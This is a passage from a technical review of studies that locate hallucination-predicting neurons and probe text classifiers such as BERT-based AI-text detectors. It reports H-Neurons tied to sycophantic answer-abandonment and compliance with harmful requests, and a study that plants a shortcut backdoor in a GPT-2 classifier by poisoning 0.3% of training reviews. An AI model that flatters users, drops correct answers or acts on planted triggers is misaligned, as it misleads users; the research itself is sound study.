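| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
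| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

These sets are very small. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so 0.002% is about nine. The selected neurons beat random ones by 14 to 20 points on TriviaQA and by at least 7 points on the other two sets of real questions. This is good evidence that the regression finds unusually informative neurons and that they are useful beyond TriviaQA.

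The results on questions about invented things are harder to interpret. No answer to these questions can be correct, so the truthful responses are presumably refusals, which may be easy to tell from answers. In Mistral-7B, even random neurons reach 80.9% accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-Neurons do worse than both random neurons and guessing.

In the documentation for their code, Gao and colleagues say that training the probe with an L2 penalty, which keeps every neuron, typically adds 1–3% to accuracy over a sparse probe. They recommend the L2 penalty to anyone who only needs to detect hallucinations.

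### Turning the neurons up and down

To see what H-Neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering. They measured four behaviours:

- accepting a false premise in a question
- following a passage that contradicts the facts
- giving up a correct answer when the user doubts it
- helping with harmful requests

All four generally became more common as the factor increased. The average rise was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. There were exceptions, such as Gemma-3-4B, where giving up correct answers first became more common and then less. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one result.

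General damage to the model could explain some of this, since a damaged model may also abandon correct answers. Damage explains the results with misleading passages less convincingly, because the model still has to identify which answer the passage supports. But the scaling curves cover only H-Neurons, so we don't know how much scaling random neurons would have changed the same behaviours.

The neurons were selected to predict false answers to ordinary factual questions, but none of the four measures is the rate of such answers. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

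### Before instruction tuning

Gao and colleagues fitted the probes on six instruction-tuned models, then applied them without refitting to the corresponding base models. They measured performance with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, because instruction tuning can shift activations enough to make the original cutoff useless. The probes scored above 0.5, the chance level, for all six base models on all three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 for both Mistral models on TriviaQA.

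They then measured how much instruction tuning had changed each neuron's weights. H-Neurons had generally changed less than other neurons. In Mistral-Small, their average rank was about 0.97 on a scale where 1 is the least changed neuron. (For the input side, they compared only the vector $u_i$, not the gate vector $g_i$.)

This makes it unlikely that instruction tuning creates the signal. It is weaker evidence that these particular neurons were already more predictive than others before tuning, because they were compared only with guessing. Random neurons in the instruction-tuned models also do better than guessing, at 56% to 68% on TriviaQA, so the base-model test should have included random neurons too.

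### Does the selection hold up?

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They also sampled ten answers per question, but they graded the answers with a simple text-matching rule and counted refusals as incorrect. Questions that always got the answer "I don't know" therefore went into the hallucinated class. They also kept neurons with negative weights.

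They report larger gaps than the original study on two datasets, but the gaps aren't comparable. Theirs is AUROC minus 0.5, and the original is accuracy minus the accuracy of random neurons. We can make a fairer comparison using the probes that both groups trained on TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, which is the same as ordinary accuracy when the classes are equal in size.)

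| Test questions | Gao and colleagues, accuracy | Cavus and colleagues, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

So detection replicates at roughly the original level. The identity of the neurons is much less secure. Cavus and colleagues selected neurons separately on each dataset and ran the stability checks described earlier:

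| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average bootstrap overlap | Also at the top of the L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close counterpart outside the set. For sets of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means the sets selected from two bootstrap samples share about six neurons. The probe's performance can also vary between runs. On NQ-Open, its AUROC was 0.628 in one run and 0.702 in another.

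The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.29. Resampling the TriviaQA questions gave a bootstrap overlap of only 0.47, so we can't expect a much higher overlap between sets selected on different questions. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none.

The NQ-Open probe still transferred to BioASQ, with an AUROC of 0.809, even though the two probes share no neurons. The BioASQ probe did worse on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.646 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. It still ranked the answers slightly better than chance, but its cutoff no longer separated them, so anyone using it on new questions would have to recalibrate it first.

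Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected in Gemma 3 4B on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and in MedGemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it by itself, but warn that it may just represent a cluster of correlated neurons.

### A closer look at suppression

Cavus and colleagues then set the selected neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and measured how often the model answered correctly. Each condition used 500 questions and five random seeds. As a control, they did the same with random neurons from the same layers.

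| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They conclude that this confirms the causal part of the H-Neurons claim. But accuracy fell when these neurons were switched off, whereas we might expect it to rise if the neurons cause false answers.

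The fall in accuracy doesn't refute the claim either. Some of the neurons may have had negative weights, and removing neurons that are more active in true answers could easily lower accuracy. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish refusals from false answers. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 falsely. With its H-Neurons switched off, it guesses less and gives 47 correct answers, 35 false ones and 18 refusals. Its accuracy has fallen by 3 points, although it hallucinates much less. We'd expect this if H-Neurons make a model too likely to answer. Mild damage to the model would also lower accuracy, and that explanation fits the results slightly better, because doubling the activations lowered accuracy too.

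The effect is also small. On 500 questions, the drop from 0.496 to 0.472 is 12 answers, compared with 7 for random neurons. The choice of neurons therefore accounts for about 5 answers in 500.

The reported p-value, below 0.001, is for the comparison between suppression and the unchanged model, not for those 5 answers. Cavus and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. The result shows that switching off these neurons has an effect, but the same might be true of many sets of neurons. With 12 answers lost out of 500, the p-value could be this low only if nearly every change went the same way, so the test probably pooled the five seeds. If the seeds reused the same questions, the results aren't independent and the p-value is too low.

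There is some reason to think that the selected neurons matter more than the random ones on TriviaQA, because the gap between them is 0.010 and accuracy varied by only 0.003 to 0.004 between seeds. On BioASQ, however, the random neurons changed accuracy by 0.018, twice as much as the selected ones and in the opposite direction, so the selected neurons' effect of 0.009 means little.

### Medical questions

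Vankadaru and colleagues (July 2026) asked whether neurons that reveal errors can also be used to correct them. They tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on each of four sets of medical questions, and ranked the neurons in each model's best layer by AUROC. The top-ranked neurons were clearly better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50 neurons, and the difference disappeared by about 300. *NeuroActiSep* found a similar pattern for general questions.

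Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many neurons. Their main results pool the four datasets, though, and the models' error rates differ enormously between them. Meditron, for example, got 74% of the questions wrong in one dataset and 5% in another. A probe could do well just by recognising which dataset a question comes from. We can work out how well from the published counts, by giving every question the average error rate of its dataset as its score:

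| Model | Probe on the best layer | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which dataset a question comes from predicts hallucination almost as well as the neurons do. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested within a single dataset, AUROC for these two models was only 0.58 to 0.61 on the two sets of exam questions. For Llama, it was at least 0.785 on all four datasets. Llama's results are therefore the best evidence that the activations contain information about errors, while the results from randomly chosen neurons in the other models may partly reflect the type of question.

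Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted an L1 probe, which kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it kept 3,046, compared with the nine or so that Gao and colleagues selected from the whole model. The two studies used different questions, penalties and amounts of data. The figure of "fewer than 0.1% of neurons" therefore depends partly on these choices, and isn't a measure of how many neurons carry the signal.

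They then tried to correct errors by changing activations, using the neurons with the highest CETT and two directions that separate wrong answers from right ones. Changing selected neurons shifted the results by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger changes didn't make correct answers reliably more or less likely. McNemar's tests comparing targeted changes with controls showed no significant difference in any of the 16 combinations after correction for multiple tests.

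Some of those tests had little chance of detecting an effect because a few held-out sets contained fewer than 50 errors. But the confidence interval rules out a large average advantage for the selected neurons. If we read the shifts as changes in accuracy, the interval still allows an advantage of about one percentage point, which is close to what Cavus and colleagues found on TriviaQA.

### Other kinds of task

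Gao and colleagues' probes, trained on trivia, also worked on biomedical questions, but both datasets ask for short facts. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi selected neurons separately for six domains (trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code) in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every probe on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Probes trained on trivia scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the other domains. Probes transferred better between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in both directions.

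Some probes did much worse than guessing. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that the same neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another.

The result may have a simpler explanation, because any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, including a wrong choice between two options. If a model says "yes" too often when asked whether code is vulnerable, and "no" too often when asked whether an action is wrong, then a neuron that is active when the model is about to say "yes" will predict errors on code and correct answers on morals, even if it has nothing to do with truth. The code probe also barely worked on code (AUROC 0.563 in this model), and the moral test had only 66 examples.

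Poor transfer doesn't prove that each domain has its own mechanism. Suppose two neurons are highly correlated on trivia, but only one of them also predicts errors in law. The lasso may pick the neuron that works only on trivia because it is slightly better there. The probe will then fail in law, even though a neuron exists that works in both domains. Selecting neurons on several domains at once would help test whether such a neuron exists.

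Other kinds of hallucination detector also fail to transfer, not just those built on small sets of neurons. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested leading methods based on models' internal representations and found that they all performed close to chance on data unlike their training data.

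Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the selected neurons in three models, using 200 questions per domain. Setting them to zero raised the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which is about 7 answers out of 3,600 and not statistically significant. Tripling them changed the error rate even less, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect. Suppressing the wrong domain's neurons changed the error rate by only 0.01 points, although they warn that doing so might increase hallucination.

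### Fake citations

The best evidence that suppression can help comes from a narrower task. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic papers from memory and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (an identification number) of each. They selected neurons for each field with an elastic net and kept those it chose in more than 60% of 20 random half-samples. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this threshold.

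They then set the neurons for one field at a time to zero and asked for new references. The table shows the percentage of references in which that field was correct.

| Field | Neurons | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
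| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Setting the selected neurons to zero improved titles and authors by over 6 points but made years and venues worse. Setting random neurons to zero made every field worse. With only 100 references requested per condition, the gain in titles amounts to six or seven references. The comparison with random neurons gives a p-value of 0.062, but with only five fields the p-value could not have been below 0.031, so the result is inconclusive.

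Removing so few random neurons lowers the score on titles by a surprising 16 points, possibly because the model chooses which papers to list and any small change can alter that choice. Some of the improvement in titles could then come from citing better-known papers rather than recalling the same papers more accurately. Asking the model for the details of a fixed list of papers would separate these two effects.

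Amplification is less informative because it seems to cause general damage. When Chen and colleagues multiplied the title neurons by four, title accuracy fell to 4.7%, author accuracy to zero, and DOI accuracy to 2.4%.

### Which disagreements are real

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies counted:

| Study | What counts as a hallucination | What the intervention measured |
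|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A false answer in all ten samples, with no refusals | Four kinds of compliance |
| Cavus and colleagues | No correct answer in ten samples, with refusals counted as incorrect | Accuracy on factual questions |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | A wrong answer to a medical question | Accuracy on medical questions |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Any wrong answer, including a wrong classification | Error rate in six domains |
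| Chen and colleagues | A wrong detail in a citation | Accuracy of each detail |

Differences between the neurons selected in these studies may mean even less. When Vankadaru and colleagues selected the top 50 neurons at different token positions, the sets shared at most about three. In the same layer, ranking neurons by CETT instead of by their gate halves kept only one to four of the top 50, although the two measures predict errors about equally well. Gao and colleagues read activations at the answer tokens, and Vankadaru and colleagues read them around the end of the prompt, so we should expect them to find different neurons even in the same model.

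The studies disagree about how general the neurons are. Gao and colleagues describe a single disposition behind hallucination, flattery and unsafe compliance, while Vaddi and Vaddi argue that each domain has its own neurons. The evidence for transfer between sets of factual questions is fairly good, but none of it shows that the same neurons explain errors in tasks as different as trivia and code.

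The studies disagree less about control than they seem to, because nobody has repeated the compliance experiments with matched random neurons. Gao and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the later studies. A useful next experiment would suppress only the neurons with positive weights, compare the effect with that of suppressing random neurons that contribute equally to the layer's output, and count false answers and refusals separately.

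## What selected neurons show about text classifiers

A text classifier can be a model fine-tuned to classify text itself, or a probe attached to a model trained for something else. When researchers change a neuron, we first have to ask whether the change affects the fine-tuned model or the probe.

### Detecting AI text with frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald used probes to look for units in frozen BERT that help separate AI-written from human text. The 9,216 units they examined are hidden-state dimensions, not feed-forward neurons. They took the texts from RAID, a benchmark for AI-text detectors, and studied six text generators separately. Two of the generators, GPT-2 and MPT, are base models, and the other four were trained to follow instructions.

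For each generator, they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans. They fitted the lasso 15 times by running five-fold cross-validation three times, each with a different division into folds. They called a unit stable if at least 12 of the 15 fits selected it. A second probe, with only a squared penalty, used all 9,216 units.

| Generator | Average overlap between fits | Stable units | Accuracy, all units | Accuracy, stable units only | Stable units in layer 12 |
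|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 60 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 30% |
| Mistral | 0.72 | 45 | 97.1% | 93.4% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 0.76 | 48 | 98.6% | 96.0% | 33% |
| Cohere | 0.75 | 62 | 90.5% | 86.5% | 31% |
| GPT-2 | 0.67 | 60 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 13% |
| MPT | 0.74 | 52 | 97.2% | 94.4% | 4% |

The overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76 are far above chance, but any two fits shared at least about three-quarters of their training texts. Blicharz and Grunwald also tried smaller samples from a pool of about 10,000 texts. With 5,000 texts, where two random samples would share about half, the overlap was 0.58 to 0.68. With 2,000, where they would share a fifth, it was 0.46 to 0.62. Smaller samples also make the selection noisier, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the samples sharing fewer texts.

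A probe on the stable units alone reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, at most 4.6 points below the probe on all the units. The stable set came from all 15 fits, so the test texts influenced which units were in it, though with this many texts the effect is probably small. The more serious problem is that Blicharz and Grunwald don't report the accuracy of random sets of the same size.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPIN*, compared selected neurons with random ones for sentiment classification in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. One selected neuron per layer gave 93.7% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for one random neuron per layer. The model and task are different, but this suggests that such small selected sets would easily beat random ones in BERT too.

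### Intervening on a probe

Blicharz and Grunwald then changed the values of the 53 to 92 units each fit had selected and measured the effect on the second probe. For patching, they paired a human text with an AI text from the same domain and copied the AI text's values for the selected units into the human text's list of activations. A human text "flips" if the probe then labels it as AI-written. For ablation, they set each selected unit to its average over the training texts.

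| Generator | Human texts flipped, selected units | Human texts flipped, random units | Accuracy lost to ablation, selected units | Accuracy lost to ablation, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.03 points | 0.01 points |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 0.10 points | 0.00 points |
| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.11 points | 0.02 points |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 1.06 points | 0.06 points |
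| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 0.11 points | 0.00 points |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 0.05 points | 0.00 points |

The selected units flipped the labels of 10 to 16 times as many human texts as random units did. Copying human values into AI texts flipped 0.65% to 5.74% of them, 7 to 12 times as many as with random units. Ablation lowered performance by at most 0.11 points for every generator except Cohere. Blicharz and Grunwald describe the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase". "Easy" seems too strong, since about 92% of human texts kept their label even for Cohere.

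As mentioned earlier, BERT didn't run again after these changes. The second probe is linear, so patching a set of units $S$ changes its score by

$$\sum_{j\in S}w_j\,(z_j^{\text{donor}}-z_j^{\text{target}})$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for unit $j$ and $z_j$ is the unit's standardised activation. After standardising, the average is zero, so ablation changes the score by $-\sum_{j\in S}w_jz_j$. We could calculate both changes from a saved table of activations without having a copy of BERT.

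The formulas also help explain why patching had more effect than ablation. Suppose AI texts score +5 on average and human texts −5, and the selected units contribute 1 of those 5 points in each case. Ablation moves the average human text from −5 to −4, while patching moves it to −3. Neither changes how the average text is classified, but patching changes the classification of more borderline texts. Ablation can also correct some existing mistakes, so accuracy falls by less than the number of new mistakes would suggest.

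Unsurprisingly, the selected units beat random ones here. The lasso and the second probe were trained on the same texts and labels, so they probably rely on some of the same units. The high ratios show that the units that matter to the two probes partly overlap. Blicharz and Grunwald say that the units drive "the probe's" predictions, but a reader could easily take "causal relevance" in their abstract as a claim about BERT.

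To intervene on BERT, we would change a unit in layer 5, for example, then rerun layers 6 to 12 and apply the probe to the new hidden states. The later layers might amplify the change or cancel it. Patching the saved table leaves their values unchanged, so a patched text combines a layer-5 value from one text with later values that BERT computed from another. Rerunning BERT would show whether the layer-5 unit supplies information to later layers, but the probe would still make the decision.

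The interventions do give good evidence of redundancy. When Blicharz and Grunwald kept the second probe but set every unit except the stable ones to its average, accuracy was between 82% and 97%. So the probe can do well with little besides these units, and almost as well without the selected ones. Removing a larger group has a clearer effect. For MPT, ablating 784 units that each separate the classes well lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, while ablating the lasso's 61 lowered it by 0.05. Blicharz and Grunwald treat the smaller loss as an advantage of the lasso, but it only shows that other units can make up for the missing ones.

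### New generators and possible cues

In the study's transfer test, the test texts did not influence which units were selected. Blicharz and Grunwald grouped RAID's 11 generators into five families, selected units and fitted probes on four families, and tested on the fifth. Probes on 91 to 125 selected units reached 76.3% to 93.7% accuracy, compared with 88.6% to 99.7% for probes on all the units.

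The selected units are reported to keep 86% to 94% of the full probe's accuracy, but this measure is flattering because guessing already gives 50% if the classes are balanced. For the Cohere family, the selected units scored 26.3 points above guessing and the full probe 38.6, so they kept 68% of the full probe's improvement over guessing. For LLaMA, the best case, they kept 88%. The human texts may also make the test easier, because they are the passages from which the generators produced their texts. If different generators used the same passages, some human test texts were also in the training data.

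The layers of the stable units also differ between generators. Layer 12 contains 30% to 36% of the units for the instruction-tuned generators and a much lower share for the two base models. An even spread across layers would put 8% there. Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that layer 12 responds to something that instruction tuning adds to a model's writing, but they call this a working hypothesis because it rests on two base models. RAID also includes the base version of Mistral and a chat version of MPT. Comparing each model with its own tuned version would be a better test because it would remove most other differences.

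To find out what the units respond to, they took the ten stable units with the largest weights for each generator and correlated them with word length, sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. The strongest correlation for each generator was between 0.41 and 0.54 in size, which explains 16% to 29% of the variance. They conclude that no single surface cue explains the selection. This seems right for these four cues, but the correlations were calculated on human and AI texts together. If a generator uses longer words than people do, any unit that predicts AI text will tend to correlate with word length. Calculating the correlations separately for each group would avoid this.

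They also argue against there being a general detector of word length, because the correlation is positive for some generators and negative for others. But this compares correlations from different units. Two units each had the strongest correlation for two generators, and each unit's correlation had the same sign for both. Features learned by sparse autoencoders might be easier to interpret. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues extracted such features from the hidden states of Gemma 2 for the same task in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*.

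### Removing neurons from a fine-tuned detector

In *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Borile and Abrate (2025) fine-tuned BERT to detect AI-written student essays on two topics, car-free cities and distance learning. Detectors like this often do badly on other kinds of text, and Borile and Abrate suspected that some of the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which they called "confounding neurons", were responding to topic instead of authorship.

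They find them by ranking neurons, not by sparse regression:

1. Choose five words that are typical of each topic, such as "car" and "usage".
2. Score every neuron by its activations on those words.
3. Keep neurons that score highly in both human and AI essays, since these are more likely to reflect the topic than the author.
4. Set the highest-ranked neurons to zero and run the detector again.

They tested the detector on essays about other topics and on four other datasets. After they removed up to 50 neurons, accuracy on HC3, a set of answers to questions, rose by 6.9 points, from about 76% to 83%. The gains on the other four test sets were 1.7 to 3.4 points. Removing random neurons had almost no effect. (One caption says that 20 neurons are enough for gains of up to 6.9 points, while the summary table lists 50. The main text also attributes the largest gain to the essays, but the table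 agrees with HC3.)

The rest of the detector still runs after the neurons are removed, so the gain in accuracy is evidence about the detector's own decisions. But the reported gains are probably too high. Borile and Abrate removed neurons one at a time, plotted accuracy on the test sets, and took the gains from those curves. They don't describe using separate data to choose how many neurons to remove. Someone using the method on new text would have to choose the number in advance, and might choose a worse one.

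They also repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The average gain was 5.2 points on HC3, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and 2.0 points on other essay topics, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The improvement in this setting seems real, though it varies a lot on HC3. When they trained on HC3 instead, accuracy rose 4.1 points on its other topics but changed by less than a point on the essays and on a set of news articles.

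A few examples of the new kind of text might help in choosing neurons. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to ten examples from a new task to decide which neurons to remove from a single layer.

Borile and Abrate also tested the idea of confounding neurons using topics found automatically. Some of these topics separated human from AI essays almost perfectly, and removing the neurons for these topics lowered accuracy on HC3 from 76% to 70%. We would expect this drop if the neurons also carried information about authorship. The method therefore needs topics that both people and AI systems have written about.

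### Fifty neurons or ten thousand

Borile and Abrate scored neurons in two ways. Integrated gradients estimates how much a neuron contributes to the model's output. Let $F(a)$ be the detector's output as a function of one neuron's activation on a topic word, with everything else fixed. The score is

$$a\int_0^1F'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha=F(a)-F(0)$$

This is the change in output from setting the neuron to zero on that word. The calculation used five steps to approximate the integral.

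Average precision instead measures how well a neuron's activation predicts the topic. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it does not depend on how the detector uses the neuron. Nearly half of all neurons had high scores.

| Ranking | What gets a high score | Neurons removed | Accuracy on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Affecting the detector's output at topic words | 50 | 76% to 83% |
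| Average precision | Predicting the topic | 10,000 | 76% to 82% |

Using integrated gradients, Borile and Abrate found single neurons whose removal raised accuracy by about 3 points. They found no such neurons with average precision, but they used it to remove more than a quarter of the network's feed-forward neurons while improving accuracy.

The two sets may work for the same reason. The set of 10,000 would contain about 14 of the 50 neurons in the smaller set by chance, and it might contain most of them. We could test this by removing the 10,000 while leaving those 50 in place. If the gain disappeared, a few neurons would explain both results. If it remained, the effect would be spread more widely, or removing so many neurons might have a general effect unrelated to topic. The random control covered only small sets, so we'd also need to remove 10,000 random neurons.

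Accuracy can also improve without the detector getting better at separating the classes. Suppose HC3 had 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts, and the original detector labelled 460 of the human texts and 980 of the AI texts as AI-written. Its accuracy would be 76%. If removing neurons lowered every text's score by the same amount, the detector might label only 270 human and 930 AI texts as AI-written. Accuracy would rise to 83%, but the order of the scores would not change, so the AUROC would stay the same. Raising the detector's cutoff by that amount, without removing any neurons, would give the same accuracy.

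Borile and Abrate report accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't rule this out. They say the detector's specificity increased on unfamiliar text, which usually means it wrongly flagged fewer human texts. A fairer test would compare AUROC before and after, or give the original detector a new cutoff for each dataset.

Removing the top two neurons made the clusters for different topics merge in a two-dimensional map of the detector's final hidden states. This is some evidence that the removal erased topic information. Such maps can hide information, so refitting a topic probe after the removal would be a better test.

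They also ranked neurons by their effect at the marker that BERT uses for classification. These "detection neurons" were mostly in the last layers, while the confounding neurons were mostly in early ones. But removing the top 50 detection neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.7 points. As with frozen BERT, a small set of neurons can be closely related to the task without the classifier depending on it much.

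### Before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change where in a model the selected neurons lie. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, ranked hidden-state dimensions by elastic-net weights in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after fine-tuning each model on six tasks. Their labels were linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, not the fine-tuned classifiers' decisions.

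Fine-tuning moved the highest-ranked units towards the lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet but left them roughly where they were in BERT. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy for new probes on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked 5% of units, before and after fine-tuning for sentiment.

| Model | Top 5%, before | Bottom 5%, before | Top 5%, after | Bottom 5%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
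| RoBERTa | 96.7% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 60.4% |
| XLNet | 96.5% | 91.2% | 95.0% | 35.2% |

Before fine-tuning, almost any 5% of units carries enough of this information. Afterwards, the choice of units matters a great deal in RoBERTa and XLNet, because much of the network no longer carries it. A ranking always puts some units at the top, so the top-ranked units may have shifted to lower layers only because the upper layers lost the information.

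None of this shows that the classifiers use parts of speech. Durrani and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by removing either the top six or the bottom six layers. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, removing the bottom layers reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 86.4% to 61.6%, but BERT's only from 84.0% to 78.4%. They suggest that RoBERTa lost more accuracy because its linguistic information is mostly in those layers. But on a question-answering task, XLNet and BERT both lost 7.4 points, although XLNet's linguistic information had also stayed in the lower layers. Lower layers do many other things, so removing them doesn't test linguistic knowledge alone.

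### Building a classifier from selected neurons

Jiao and colleagues used neuron selection to build a better classifier instead of explaining an existing one. *SPIN* fits a lasso to each layer, usually on feed-forward activations averaged over the text. It keeps the neurons with the largest weights, up to a chosen share of the layer's total, then fits a new classifier on the selected neurons from all layers without changing the language model.

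On IMDb film reviews, *SPIN* raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.9% for GPT2-XL and from 90.5% to 96.1% for Flan-T5-XL, compared with a classifier on the final layer. The best fine-tuned model the paper cites scored 96.2%. Neuron selection accounts for only part of the improvement, because *SPIN* also uses more layers and often combines tokens differently. Selected neurons beat random ones by 23.8 points with one neuron per layer but by only 3.7 points with 100, and the advantage also shrank for hallucination.

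The results for models already fine-tuned on film reviews are more informative about existing classifiers. *SPIN* raised accuracy from 94.7% to 95.7% for RoBERTa, from 94.1% to 94.5% for GPT-2, and by less than 0.1 points for DistilBERT. A probe that is more accurate than the classifier whose neurons it reads must be using those neurons differently, so it can't be an exact description of how the classifier decides.

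### From selected neurons to claims about a classifier

A selection can suggest that a cue is available to a classifier, that the classifier uses a shortcut, or that it processes something at a particular depth. Each of these needs a different test:

| Reading | What the selection provides | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| A cue is available | A few neurons predict the cue on new texts, and do better than random ones | Repeat on texts from another source, with the cue in both classes |
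| The classifier uses a shortcut | A selected neuron responds to something irrelevant to the task | Remove the cue from the text, then change the neuron inside the classifier and rerun the later layers |
| The cue matters at a certain depth | The selected neurons are mostly in certain layers | Patch components in different layers and measure the effect on the decision |

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show that a cue may predict the label without being a shortcut. They asked a language model to suggest surface patterns in training texts, kept ten that predicted the labels in MNLI, and had a language model rewrite sentences to remove each pattern while keeping the correct label. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa's on six.

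One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher for pairs with this pattern, but neither model relied on it. A lasso fitted to the correct labels might well select a neuron that detects the pattern, and we'd be wrong to call the pattern a shortcut. Fitting the lasso to the classifier's own predictions would be a little better, but those are usually correct too, so the pattern would still predict them.

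For film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns and found that BERT depended on none of them. BERT may still rely on words of praise, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment and so may often have replaced one word of praise with another. The edits can also change more than the intended pattern, so a change in the prediction may overstate how much that pattern matters.

To test whether the neuron that responds to rows of stars affects a fine-tuned classifier, we could first delete the stars from each review and see whether the classifier's decision changes. If it does, we could leave the stars in and give the neuron the activation it has without them. A similar change in the decision would show that the stars affect the classifier through this neuron. If the decision stays the same, the stars may affect it through other parts of the network.

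Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced such a route in a GPT-2 classifier for film reviews. They created the shortcut by putting one actor's name only in favourable training reviews and a second actor's name only in unfavourable ones. Changing 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to create it. When they put the second actor's name into favourable reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%.

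They then replaced the actor's name with a neutral one and patched components one at a time. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect on the decision. No feed-forward layer had much direct effect, but feed-forward layers, especially the first, had a large indirect effect by changing what those heads read from the name. The planted names had lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, and switching the heads off reduced that loss to 6 points.

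A search limited to feed-forward neurons could find ones that respond to the actor's name, but it would miss the attention heads that carry the information to the decision. A probe at the end of the review might find the cue only in late layers, after attention has moved it there, even though the first layer had already processed the name. The depth of the selected neurons therefore shows where a probe at that position can read the cue, which may not be where the classifier first recognises it or where it affects the decision.
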